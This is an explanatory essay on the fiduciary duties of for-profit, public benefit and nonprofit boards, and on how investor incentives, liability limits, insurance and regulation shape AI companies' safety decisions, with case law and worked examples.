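# Fiduciary duties of for-profit and nonprofit boards, and how investors affect safety decisions

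## What directors owe, and why safety divides investors from the public

A corporation's board of directors holds the legal power to run it. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose, and not for their own gain. Directors of an ordinary business serve the company and its stockholders, while directors of a nonprofit serve its mission. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of other people and a public benefit named in its founding document.

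The difference has drawn attention because companies building advanced AI have chosen different legal forms, though they all say they want AI to benefit humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three of them. Google belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, later added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and in October 2025 moved its business into a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust alongside it. It is harder to tell whether the legal form makes any difference when safety costs money, and explaining why takes some company law and a little arithmetic.

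### What a board does

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a company's board, rather than its stockholders, manages the business or directs the people who do. Delaware's rules matter outside the state because many large American companies are incorporated there and other states have similar provisions, as the law textbook Open Casebook points out. The board settles long-term plans and hires and fires the chief executive. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on some major transactions. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without a reason. A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, may also give one class of stock the right to elect its own directors, which is one way for an investor to get a board seat.

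When a company has a risky product ready to sell, the decision to wait belongs to the board or to managers the board chose and can dismiss. Stockholders cannot order a release, but they can replace the people who refuse one.

### Care, loyalty and oversight

*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) explains fiduciary duty through an old New York case, *Meinhard v. Salmon*. Two men leased and developed a property together. Near the end of the lease, the landlord offered one of them, Salmon, a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling his partner. The court held that he had breached his duty. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a fiduciary owes "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", meaning a strict loyalty that leaves no room for private advantage.

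*The Delaware Way*, a short public guide from the State of Delaware, describes the two fiduciary duties that Delaware law imposes on company directors, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to obtain the information that matters, critically read what managers give them, and deliberate properly, but it doesn't require their decisions to be right. Courts intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do, and even then a company's charter may free directors from paying damages.

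The duty of loyalty is stricter, and no charter can remove liability for breaching it. It requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, without conflicting interests of their own. A director who knowingly approves an illegal plan breaches this duty, no matter how profitable the plan would be.

The duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight, also called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors must set up reporting on serious risks and act on the warnings they receive. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board must at least try to do this. The court also acknowledged that such claims are hard to win, because a plaintiff must show bad faith, not merely that the system worked badly. In 2021 a lower Delaware court let a similar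 claim proceed against directors of Boeing (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Boeing*, 2021). Stockholders brought both cases as derivative suits, which are lawsuits on the corporation's behalf, and alleged a wrong to the company. People injured by a product can sue the company for damages, but that claim does not involve the directors' fiduciary duties.

All of this is subject to the business judgment rule, a presumption under which courts do not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out to have been foolish. If a board commissions a thorough report on a product's dangers, reads it, debates it for two days and then approves a lawful release, it has very probably met its duties. So has a board that reads the same report and decides to wait because an accident could ruin the company. The duties govern whose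 interests directors must serve and how carefully they must decide, but leave the decision itself mostly to them.

### Three legal forms

A public benefit corporation keeps nearly all of the ordinary corporate duties described above, since the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* treats it as a for-profit company with extra requirements. The main addition is that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not rank the three, and Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.

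A nonprofit differs more deeply because it may not pay its surplus to those who control it, a rule called the nondistribution constraint. It may still charge for its services and take in more than it spends. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, notes that directors of a charitable nonprofit cannot take a share of its earnings. Latsonas compares the arrangement to a friend who collects donations to save a library by cycling the length of Japan. She may deduct the cost of the trip, but the rest must go to the library.

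| | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the duty serves | The corporation and its stockholders | The corporation and its stockholders, but directors must balance returns with the interests of those affected and a stated public benefit | The stated mission |
| Who appoints directors | Stockholders; the charter may give one class of stock its own seats | Stockholders, on the same terms | Members, if there are any; otherwise usually the existing board |
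| Who may receive profit | Stockholders | Stockholders | Nobody who controls it; any surplus stays with the mission |
| Who can sue over the duty | Stockholders, usually by derivative suit | For the balancing duty, stockholders with at least 2% of the shares (in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) | Mainly the state attorney general; not donors or intended beneficiaries |

Founders can change some of these defaults, as OpenAI has. According to Ebrahim, its nonprofit foundation owns about 26% of the public benefit corporation, slightly less than Microsoft does, yet the foundation's board appoints all of the company's directors. The bottom row is harder to change. A member of the public who could be hurt by a product ordinarily cannot sue, under any of the three forms, on the grounds that the directors gave too little weight to safety.

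### When safety costs money

Much safety work creates no conflict between investors and the public. A company that repairs a fault before its customers notice protects both them and its own sales. Conflict arises when there is a safety trade-off, a choice in which reducing risk to others requires the company to give up money, time or market position. The conflict is most acute when the harm is external, meaning that it falls on people outside the company and the company does not pay for it.

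One source of external harm is limited liability, the rule that an investor in a corporation can lose only the money invested. Victims can claim what the company has, but normally not the stockholders' personal property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, gives the usual defence of the rule, that it acts as a subsidy to entrepreneurship. The paper adds that "limited liability does not mean no liability". The company itself still owes damages, and courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make an owner pay. But when the damage exceeds everything the company has, the victims usually bear the rest.

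Suppose a company worth $400 billion is about to release a product that has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and the accident would do $5 trillion of harm. The company could cut the chance to 0.5% by delaying the release, but this would cost it $12 billion through lost sales and a weaker position against rivals.

For the public, a 1% chance of losing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $50 billion, and the delay reduces that to $25 billion. Avoiding $25 billion of expected harm is worth spending $12 billion, even if the $12 billion counts in full as a loss to society.

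The same accident could cost stockholders at most the $400 billion their company is worth. Their expected loss is $4 billion without the delay and $2 billion with it, so they would be paying $12 billion to save $2 billion, which leaves them about $10 billion worse off. Even a delay that removed the danger completely would be worth only $4 billion to them.

The general rule is that a delay pays stockholders only if

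*fall in probability × the smaller of (harm, company value) > cost of the delay.*

The public's test uses the full harm instead of the smaller figure. The two tests give the same answer whenever the company could pay for all the damage it might do, but they can differ when the damage would exceed what it could pay. In the example, any delay costing between $2 billion and $25 billion is worthwhile for the public but a loss for the owners.

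As a company grows, its stockholders have more to lose in an accident, so a delay that costs a fixed amount becomes more worthwhile to them. In the example, they would break even on the delay if the company were worth $2.4 trillion. SAN reported in June 2026, in *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, that Anthropic was already worth nearly $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, the same delay would save stockholders $5 billion instead of $2 billion. But a bigger company usually also loses more by waiting. When the harm from an accident exceeds the company's value, a delay benefits stockholders only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more percentage points than the percentage of the company's value it costs. In the example, it lowers the chance by half a point and costs 3% of the value. If the cost of waiting rises in proportion to the company's value, growth does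 not make the delay any more worthwhile to stockholders.

The reasoning behind the rule comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). A party is judgment proof when it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since they lose $30,000 either way. In his model, the best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the harm. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any accident regardless of fault, but cannot cover the full harm, instead minimises the cost of care plus that probability times their own assets. The fewer assets they have, the less care they take, and below some level they take none.

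Shavell also considered the earlier decision of whether to take up a dangerous activity at all. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay for most of that damage. Similarly, the $400 billion company's product carries $50 billion of expected harm, but stockholders would bear only $4 billion of it. They would gain from releasing the product for a profit of $10 billion, even though society would be far better off if nobody built it.

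### What narrows the gap

The example already assumes strong liability, with courts making the company pay until nothing is left, but the form of liability can still matter. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, and caution only makes paying less likely. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing. Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care. If a court would regard the delay as proper care, delaying saves the stockholders their whole expected bill of $4 billion rather than half of it. That would justify a delay costing $3 billion but not one costing $12 billion.

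Legislators can also widen the gap. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes a state bill, SB 3444, that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced AI from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. Developers would also have to publish a safety plan. Legal experts told Munis in April 2026 that the bill was unlikely to pass. Under such a law, an accident like the one in the example would cost stockholders only the lost business, which would further weaken the case for delay.

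Insurance works differently because the company pays before anything goes wrong. If it had to insure against the full $5 trillion, a fair premium would be $50 billion without the delay and $25 billion with it. Waiting would save the company $25 billion, so its owners would want what the public wants. This works only if the insurer can see whether the company is being careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot, because the insured party then has less to lose from an accident.

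The other obstacle is that nobody sells such a policy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion, or 0.4% of the harm in the example. A policy of that size would make the delay worth about $100 million more to stockholders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI. Companies have little reason to seek more cover. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a party that cannot pay the full damages gains little by insuring against them, because much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

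Losing its reputation or the right to keep selling can be expensive for a company. Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a summary of the case for law students, puts Boeing's costs from the two 737 MAX crashes at about $22.5 billion by 2020. A board that had foreseen those costs would have had a purely financial reason to spend billions on prevention. Market pressure of this kind works better when the people at risk are customers, who can go elsewhere, than when they never bought anything. As with liability, the most a company can lose this way is what it is worth.

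Regulation can avoid that limit, since a rule that requires testing before release applies whether or not the company could pay for an accident. Directors may not break the law for profit, so once the law requires a delay for testing, a loyal board has to accept it even if stockholders would be richer without it. Criminal penalties can also deter people who have few assets to lose. Shavell cautions that rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge of what to require. A company that obeys them still does not bear the expected cost of the remaining harm, so it may take up dangerous activities too readily.

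### What the example assumes

The example treats the probabilities as known, but real boards often disagree about them. A director who believes that the chance of an accident is 0.01%, and that delay would halve it, will put the benefit to the public at $250 million. On that estimate the delay isn't worth $12 billion to anyone, and the director can refuse it without considering profit. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a director is motivated by profit or honestly disagrees about the risk, particularly when the optimistic estimate is also the more profitable one.

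In the example, the company alone bears the cost of waiting, whereas in real life a delay can also harm the public, as when patients need a medicine that is late. The example also assumes that no competitor releases an equally dangerous product in the meantime. If one did, the public would still face much of the risk, and the company would still bear the full cost of waiting. Trout thinks other distortions in AI, including the race for market share, matter more than inability to pay. That judgment rests on a test liability of $20 billion, which Alphabet or Microsoft could easily pay, but they, like every other company, could not pay $5 trillion. Still, a race would worsen the problem in the example too, because each month's delay would cost the company more.

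The example assumes that stockholders own only this company and care about nothing else. Many real investors hold shares across the whole economy, so a $5 trillion disaster would hurt their other holdings as well as the places where they live. The example also assumes that directors do exactly what serves stockholders financially, but the business judgment rule gives directors room to do otherwise, and their consciences, careers and friendships with staff can also affect their decisions.

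People disagree about how much that discretion matters and who ends up using it. One view is that directors who answer to investors will eventually weigh costs and benefits as investors do, so when the possible harm is great enough, the board's legal duty must be to a mission. Another is that for-profit boards have both the freedom and good business reasons to pay for safety, and that they regularly do. A third is that whoever supplies the money and skilled staff determines the outcome, regardless of the board's legal duties. Lévesque comes close to this view, concluding that the leading AI companies, whatever their form, all "move to the beat of the market".

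## The case for a board whose legal duty is to the mission

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want investors' interests to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Sam Altman, a co-founder and now the chief executive, said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. An open letter the following April, Not for Private Gain (2025), asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories included the economists Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Luigi Zingales, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and several former OpenAI employees.

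The coalition argues for a board legally bound to the mission because it expects the mission to conflict with investors' interests sooner or later. Building AGI may serve the mission, since whoever builds it has the most say over how safe it is. But building it requires money from investors who want a return, and at some point a release could be good for them and bad for everyone else. OpenAI's founders addressed this in advance by making commercial goals count only as a means to the mission. In its charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI even promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

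The balancing duty in a public benefit corporation does not rank the mission above profit. In May 2025, OpenAI offered to let the nonprofit keep some form of control over the new company. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) explained why choosing the company's directors would not be enough. A director elected by the nonprofit has the same duty to balance as one elected by investors, and might honestly conclude that profit should prevail in a given case. The nonprofit could fire that director, but the replacement would have to weigh the same facts under the same duty.

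In the earlier example of the $400 billion company, the delay cost $12 billion and was worth $25 billion to the public but only $2 billion to stockholders. A board whose duty was to humanity would wait. The board of a public benefit corporation could lawfully wait, but it could also lawfully give the stockholders' loss enough weight to justify going ahead.

The coalition's April letter overstates the difference between nonprofit and for-profit duties when it refers to a for-profit entity's "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns". Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance stockholders' interests with other interests rather than put stockholders first. The better argument is that this balancing allows directors to be cautious but does not require it. Part of the signatories' complaint is that OpenAI promised a higher standard, raised $130.5 million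 from donors as a nonprofit, and then tried to drop the promise under the pressure it was meant to withstand. They do not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

### What nonprofit directors owe

Nonprofit directors owe duties of care and loyalty, as company directors do, but *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the nonprofit directors' duties as owed to the organisation "in light of its charitable purposes". A director who approves a project that works against those purposes has therefore failed the organisation, however much money it brings in.

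Lawyers often call this fidelity to the purpose the duty of obedience, but they disagree about whether it is a separate duty. A New York judge relied on it by name in a 1999 case described below. Aprill and colleagues cite the American Law Institute's summary of nonprofit law as listing only two duties, loyalty and care. In a 1991 case that the coalition quotes, Delaware's Supreme Court described "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", which is consistent with either view.

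Whether obedience counts as a separate duty matters most when directors have deliberated carefully and have nothing personal to gain, yet still lead the organisation away from its purpose. A separate duty makes that departure a breach in itself. Without one, a court can reach the same result by holding that directors owe their loyalty to the purpose. Some legal writers accept the separate duty but would use it mainly to guide directors, and seldom to decide lawsuits.

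A nonprofit's purpose also restricts what it may do with its property. Under Delaware cases that Aprill and colleagues cite, a charity may spend an unrestricted gift only on its stated purposes. Directors can amend those purposes, but the charity's existing assets must still be used for charity, and in some states for the original purpose. Federal tax law is looser. It requires a charity that dissolves to give its remaining assets to another charity or to a government for public use, but the tax authorities care little whether the new purpose matches the old one. Loui and Horwitz, in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, argue that the law allows a nonprofit to abandon the purposes governing its assets only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI's circumstances did not qualify.

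The coalition considered control of the company the nonprofit's most important asset. OpenAI had said that the plan would leave the nonprofit very rich and free to fund health care, education and science. The coalition replied that no amount of money would let the nonprofit regain the same influence over how AGI is built. It compared the plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

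### Two hospital boards

Two court cases show how these duties work in practice. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), patients of Sibley Memorial Hospital in Washington sued several of its trustees in federal trial court, which beneficiaries of a charity can rarely do. The board had created a finance committee and an investment committee in 1960, but neither met until 1971. Instead, the hospital's administrator and treasurer managed everything. The treasurer kept much of the hospital's money at banks where other trustees held positions, in accounts that paid little or no interest. In 1971, more than a third of the nearly $4 million available for investment was in checking accounts. The trustees testified that they approved the treasurer's recommendations as a matter of course and rarely read the relevant parts of the audits critically.

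The court found no conspiracy and no sign that the trustees had profited personally, but it held that every defendant had breached their duties. It ruled that trustees may delegate investment decisions but must supervise the people who make them. Trustees must also disclose their interest in any deal with a firm they are connected to, and must not vote for the deal.

The court judged the trustees by the standard for company directors, which is more lenient than the one for trustees of a private trust, because running a large hospital is much like running a business. The judge removed no trustees and awarded no damages. He ordered a written investment policy and regular disclosure of dealings with trustees' banks, and he required each new trustee to read his opinion. Such rulings are uncommon. The law firm Pillsbury calls a later ruling against the directors of another nonprofit, Lemington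 Home, "unusual but not unique". An appeals court reversed the punitive damages against five directors in that case.

Sibley Hospital had no stockholders pressing for profit, and its board still neglected its money for more than a decade. A legal duty to a mission does not make busy, part-time directors pay attention. An AI company's board would have the same difficulty paying attention to a long technical report on a model's dangers.

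The New York case, *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (Fried, 1999), gives the mission-duty view more support. The hospital, founded in 1869, was known worldwide for its specialities, but its finances were weakening. In October 1998 a group of its doctors wrote to the board about mismanagement. One testified that the board's president asked him to get the letter withdrawn and said that otherwise "I'm going to sell the hospital". The president said he did not recall anything about selling.

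In January 1999 a cancer centre made an unexpected bid for the hospital's buildings on the Upper East Side of Manhattan. The board hired an investment bank to advise on its options, for $100,000 plus 1% of the value of any deal. At least two directors did not know that the bank would earn the 1% only if a deal went through. The bank reported that the hospital had no value as a business but that its land was very valuable. In February the directors present voted unanimously to sell for as close to $45 million as possible, although an appraiser had valued the property at $46 million to $55 million. They planned to close the hospital and use the proceeds for walk-in diagnostic and treatment centres in poorer parts of the city.

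Two other hospital groups offered to keep the hospital open. Lenox Hill Hospital promised at least $3 million a year for ten years or more. Continuum Health Partners offered to guarantee the hospital's losses for five years, but the bank never told the board about this offer. When Continuum's chairman said he wanted to preserve the hospital and had no interest in buying the land, the bank's representative answered that the board had already decided to sell.

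Under New York law, a charity needs a court's approval to sell nearly all its assets. The state attorney general opposed this sale, and Judge Bernard Fried refused to approve it. He held that the terms were unfair because the board had ignored the hospital's value as a working institution. He also held that the sale did not promote the hospital's purposes, because the directors had decided to sell first and then devised a new mission to fit the sale. He wrote that the duty of obedience requires a board to try first to preserve its original mission, and to turn away from it only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort".

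The hospital survived because the law required its board to get a court's approval for the sale. The directors had a duty to the mission and no investors, yet a large offer for the land was enough to make them abandon that mission. Releasing a product early or shortening its testing is an ordinary business decision that no court has to approve. The case is good evidence that a duty to a mission can block the sale of a charity, but much weaker evidence of how such a duty would affect the hundreds of smaller choices on which safety depends.

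### Trust where nobody can check

Another argument for nonprofits concerns incentives and would hold even if nobody ever sued a director. Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, explained nonprofits as a response to what he called contract failure. Buyers often cannot check what they have paid for. Parents do not see how a nursery treats their child during the day, and donors to famine relief do not see the food arrive. An owner can profit by cutting quality when buyers cannot see it, so people who suspect this will prefer an organisation whose managers cannot keep the savings.

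The nondistribution constraint provides that assurance. *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint* (Valentinov, 2006) describes its effect as "switching off the profit motive". Nonprofits also do more than charitable relief. *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) cites an estimate that they carry out a fifth of American research and development.

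*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) puts Hansmann's idea into a simple model. An entrepreneur first chooses whether to set up a for-profit or a nonprofit, then sells the product at an agreed price, and only afterwards decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality, so the customer has no remedy if it is poor. An owner keeps every dollar saved by cutting quality, but the head of a nonprofit can spend the savings only on perks such as better offices, shorter hours or longer holidays. Since most people would rather have the cash, a dollar of perks is worth only a fraction of a dollar to them, and the model calls this fraction *d*.

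Both kinds of manager also dislike cutting quality, because of conscience or reputation. If *b* is the personal cost of lowering quality by one unit, each manager improves quality up to the point where

*for-profit: cost of one more unit of quality = b*

*nonprofit: cost of one more unit of quality = b ÷ d*

Because *d* is less than one, *b ÷ d* is larger than *b*. The nonprofit's manager is therefore willing to spend more on the last unit of quality, so the nonprofit's product is better.

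Suppose a nursery could save $100,000 a year by hiring less able teachers once parents have paid, and the person in charge would feel $60,000 worth of guilt. An owner would make the cut, because the $100,000 gain outweighs the guilt. A nonprofit's manager can take the saving only as perks. If those are worth half their cost to the manager, the gain is $50,000, which is less than the guilt, so the manager keeps the good teachers. If the saving were $150,000, both would make the cut, because even the nonprofit's manager would gain $75,000. A manager who felt no guilt and feared no loss of reputation would make the cut in either organisation, however small the saving, because the nonprofit form reduces the gain from cutting quality but doesn't eliminate it.

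In this model, even a selfish founder might choose to give up profits, because parents expect better teaching from a nonprofit and will pay more for it. If they pay $130,000 more in total, the nonprofit earns $30,000 more than the for-profit nursery even after paying the good teachers, but its founder enjoys only half the value of the total surplus. The founder is then better off with a nonprofit only if the for-profit version would have earned less than $150,000. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude more generally that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

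Two further results matter for OpenAI. Donations tend to raise quality in a nonprofit, because a manager who already has plenty of perks cares less about spending money on more. The commitment also works only if the founder cannot later convert the organisation into a company and keep the profits, so the restrictions on charitable assets help make the original promise believable.

### From hidden quality to safety

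Safety, like the nursery's teaching, is hard for outsiders to verify. An AI company can shorten its tests before a release, and its customers may never know. The owners keep the savings, while the person who decides mostly risks a guilty conscience and a damaged reputation. If the chief executive of the $400 billion company owned 1% of it, the $12 billion delay would cost that person $120 million, less the benefit of a lower risk to the company. A nonprofit director on a fixed fee would lose almost nothing, and could more easily follow their conscience.

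In the model, poor quality hurts customers, who reward the nonprofit by paying a higher price. The comparison fails when the harm is external, because the people at risk buy nothing and so cannot reward the nonprofit. The softer incentive still works once the nonprofit exists, but founders have little commercial reason to create it. They have to want a nonprofit themselves, or donors, staff or governments have to insist on one.

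OpenAI also applied the constraint to only part of the organisation. After 2019, both employees and investors could earn returns from its capped-profit subsidiary. Aprill and colleagues note that the subsidiary warned investors in its documents that it might never make a profit and was not obliged to, and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's independent directors held no equity. The softer incentives therefore applied to the independent directors, while many of the people building and selling the product stood to gain from its success.

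### Managers, staff and prestige

Economists who accept that nonprofits have weaker profit incentives still doubt that something better replaces those incentives. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argues that nonprofit leaders have freedom almost unmatched in the economy. Nobody can take over the organisation, and boards usually choose their own successors. Nonprofits' missions are often vague, so it is hard to reward managers for achieving them.

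In Glaeser's account, the best-placed employees gradually take control, especially as the organisation grows richer and depends less on donors. Professors came to dominate universities, and doctors came to dominate hospitals that had begun as charities for the poor. Nonprofits also pursue revenue when it is available or when their income falls. Even so, Glaeser found that they do their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they have to compete for customers and donors, and that widespread looting of endowments is almost unheard of.

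In an AI organisation, senior researchers are likely to have the most influence of any employees. Their influence would support the mission if they care most about safety, but it would work against it if they care most about building the most capable system first, even if nobody is seeking a profit.

Idealism can also weaken the mechanism in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. The nursery manager holds back from cutting quality because perks are worth less than cash. A manager who is sure the organisation will do great good with its surplus may value each extra dollar as highly as any owner would.

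### Capital

Training advanced AI can cost far more than donors will give. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars, many times what it had raised in donations. OpenAI also argued in its charter that safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. It set up its capped-profit subsidiary as a compromise.

OpenAI later argued that the compromise had become a handicap. In a 2025 court filing quoted in the coalition's April letter, it said that its main competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and employees. Some of OpenAI's recent investors had insisted on a right to get their money back with interest if the company did not simplify its structure.

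The coalition answered that OpenAI had designed its structure knowing that it would be at some disadvantage against competitors. It added that investors' complaints about profit caps did not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. Both replies are sound, but if a cautious organisation falls far behind, its caution protects people only from its own products. The coalition's answer is the promise in the charter. An organisation devoted to the mission could give its researchers, computing power and technology to a safer rival. An ordinary company could not easily justify such a gift to its stockholders, so a duty to the mission would make the most difference here, although this is also the hardest step to expect from people who have spent years trying to win.

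### What "benefit humanity" requires

The Manhattan hospital's charter named the treatment of particular diseases and the training of doctors, so the judge could see that closing the hospital contradicted it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who wants to delay a model can cite that mission, and so can one who opposes the delay because they believe that even a month would lead to deaths that new medicines could have prevented, or let a less careful company get ahead. If both have studied the evidence and neither has a conflict of interest, a court has little basis for choosing between them.

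The coalition anticipated the argument that OpenAI's competitive success serves the mission. It pointed out that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI wins than if its rivals do, which needs evidence. Its April letter then listed reasons for doubt, including reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. These examples show why OpenAI's claim to be the safest winner is weak. But they all happened while a nonprofit board with a duty to the mission controlled the company, so that duty had not prevented the conduct the coalition objected to. The coalition conceded in the letter that the safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them, and asked for directors with more independence, expertise, staff and information.

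A clearer instruction to directors would help. OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the two attorneys general require the new company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed that rule but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

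The coalition also objected to a warrant (a right to receive more shares) that the nonprofit gained in the same deal. The warrant pays out only if the value of the company's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution. The nondistribution constraint doesn't remove this incentive, because the money would go to charity, not to directors. A director could vote for faster growth and sincerely believe it served the mission.

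## The case that for-profit boards can and do pay for safety

Companies with no charitable mission already spend heavily on safety. In 2022 the board of Meta, an ordinary for-profit corporation that owns Facebook and Instagram, cited $5 billion of safety spending when it opposed stockholder proposals about the harm Meta's products might do. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a stockholder then sued the directors for doing too little about that harm, and a Delaware judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the case.

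People who think for-profit boards can look after safety argue that company law lets directors spend money on it and sometimes punishes them for ignoring it. They also expect investors to want safety, because a fatal accident can destroy much of the value of their investment. The legal argument rests on a century of court decisions, most of them about companies that sold ordinary products such as cars, lipstick, coal and ice cream.

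### Profit as the purpose

Opponents usually begin with *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. Henry Ford controlled the Ford Motor Company and stopped paying special dividends, although the company was making enormous profits. He wanted to build a huge new plant and sell cars more cheaply, and he said the company had made too much money and should share its gains with the public. The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that directors must run a business corporation primarily for its stockholders' profit, and it ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford build the plant, reasoning that judges are not business experts.

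A Delaware court took a similar view in 2010, in *eBay v. Newmark*. eBay owned about 28% of craigslist, a website that runs most of its classified advertisements for free. The two men who controlled craigslist adopted a poison pill, which would have made it ruinously expensive for eBay to buy more shares. They said they were protecting the site's public-spirited culture. Chancellor William Chandler struck down the pill, but he did not order craigslist to start charging for its free advertisements. He reasoned that because the two men had chosen to form a for-profit corporation, they could not use their powers as directors to defend a policy of not increasing its value for stockholders.

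In both cases the directors lost because they openly put something else ahead of the stockholders. Ford might well have won if he had said that cheap cars would make more money in the long run. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has criticised people who deny that profit is the legal purpose of an ordinary company. In an article that Laster quotes, he wrote that directors "must make stockholder welfare their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it.

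### What a board may spend

Courts barely enforce Strine's rule, though it sounds as if it would forbid most generosity. Laster explains why by separating the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies afterwards. Directors ought to increase the company's long-run value for its stockholders, but the business judgment rule sets a far easier test. A board can therefore spend a great deal on safety and pass the judge's test, even if the spending falls short of the standard of conduct.

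Suppose the directors of a drug company spend $500 million on trials that no regulator requires. They might say a recall would cost more, or that doctors will prescribe a well-tested drug more readily. A stockholder who thinks the trials are worth only $50 million to the company has no case if the directors studied the question and believed what they said.

Courts have accepted loose links between a board's decision and profit. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a suit against the directors of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, who had refused to install lights for night games. The team's president reportedly thought night games would spoil the neighbourhood. The court observed that a decaying neighbourhood might hurt attendance or the value of the ballpark, although the directors had not offered that as their reason. Delaware's judges have also approved charitable gifts that directors rationally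 expected to help the company. When Laster dismissed the case against Meta, he wrote that directors "can and should" think about harm to society when they judge what will be good for the company, because a company that becomes a pariah will not create lasting value.

### When the company is for sale

Directors have less freedom once they decide to sell control of the company for cash. In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon was resisting a takeover by Pantry Pride. Revlon had earlier given its stockholders notes, a form of company debt, in exchange for some of their shares, and the notes had fallen in price. Pantry Pride offered $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any bid from Forstmann Little, a friendlier buyer. The board accepted Forstmann's offer of $57.25 a share, which included a promise to support the price of the notes.

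The Delaware Supreme Court held that Revlon's directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may normally look after lenders, staff or customers if doing so brings "rationally related benefits" to the stockholders. Once Revlon was for sale, its stockholders would no longer own the company and so could not receive those benefits, and the directors' job was to get the best price.

For the same reason, a board that is selling an ordinary corporation for cash cannot take a clearly lower bid because the buyer promises to handle a dangerous product more carefully. The restriction does not apply to an ordinary funding round, or to most mergers in which stockholders receive shares in a widely held company. But the highest bidder has no duty to keep the seller's safety policies, so a sale can end precautions the company took for years. A sale can also set venture investors against ordinary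 stockholders, as it did in *In re Trados*.

### Breaking the law for profit

Some economists and lawyers have argued that a company should treat a fine as a price. On this theory, if obeying a safety rule costs $20 million and the expected penalty for ignoring it is $1 million, managers should ignore it. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two scholars of company law, wrote in 1982 that managers "not only may but also should" violate economic regulations when doing so is profitable.

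Delaware's judges reject this completely. In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had a long record of safety violations, and stockholders accused its directors of letting managers put production ahead of the law. In 2011 Strine, then a trial judge, thought the accusation plausible and wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", though he declined to stop the company's sale to a rival.

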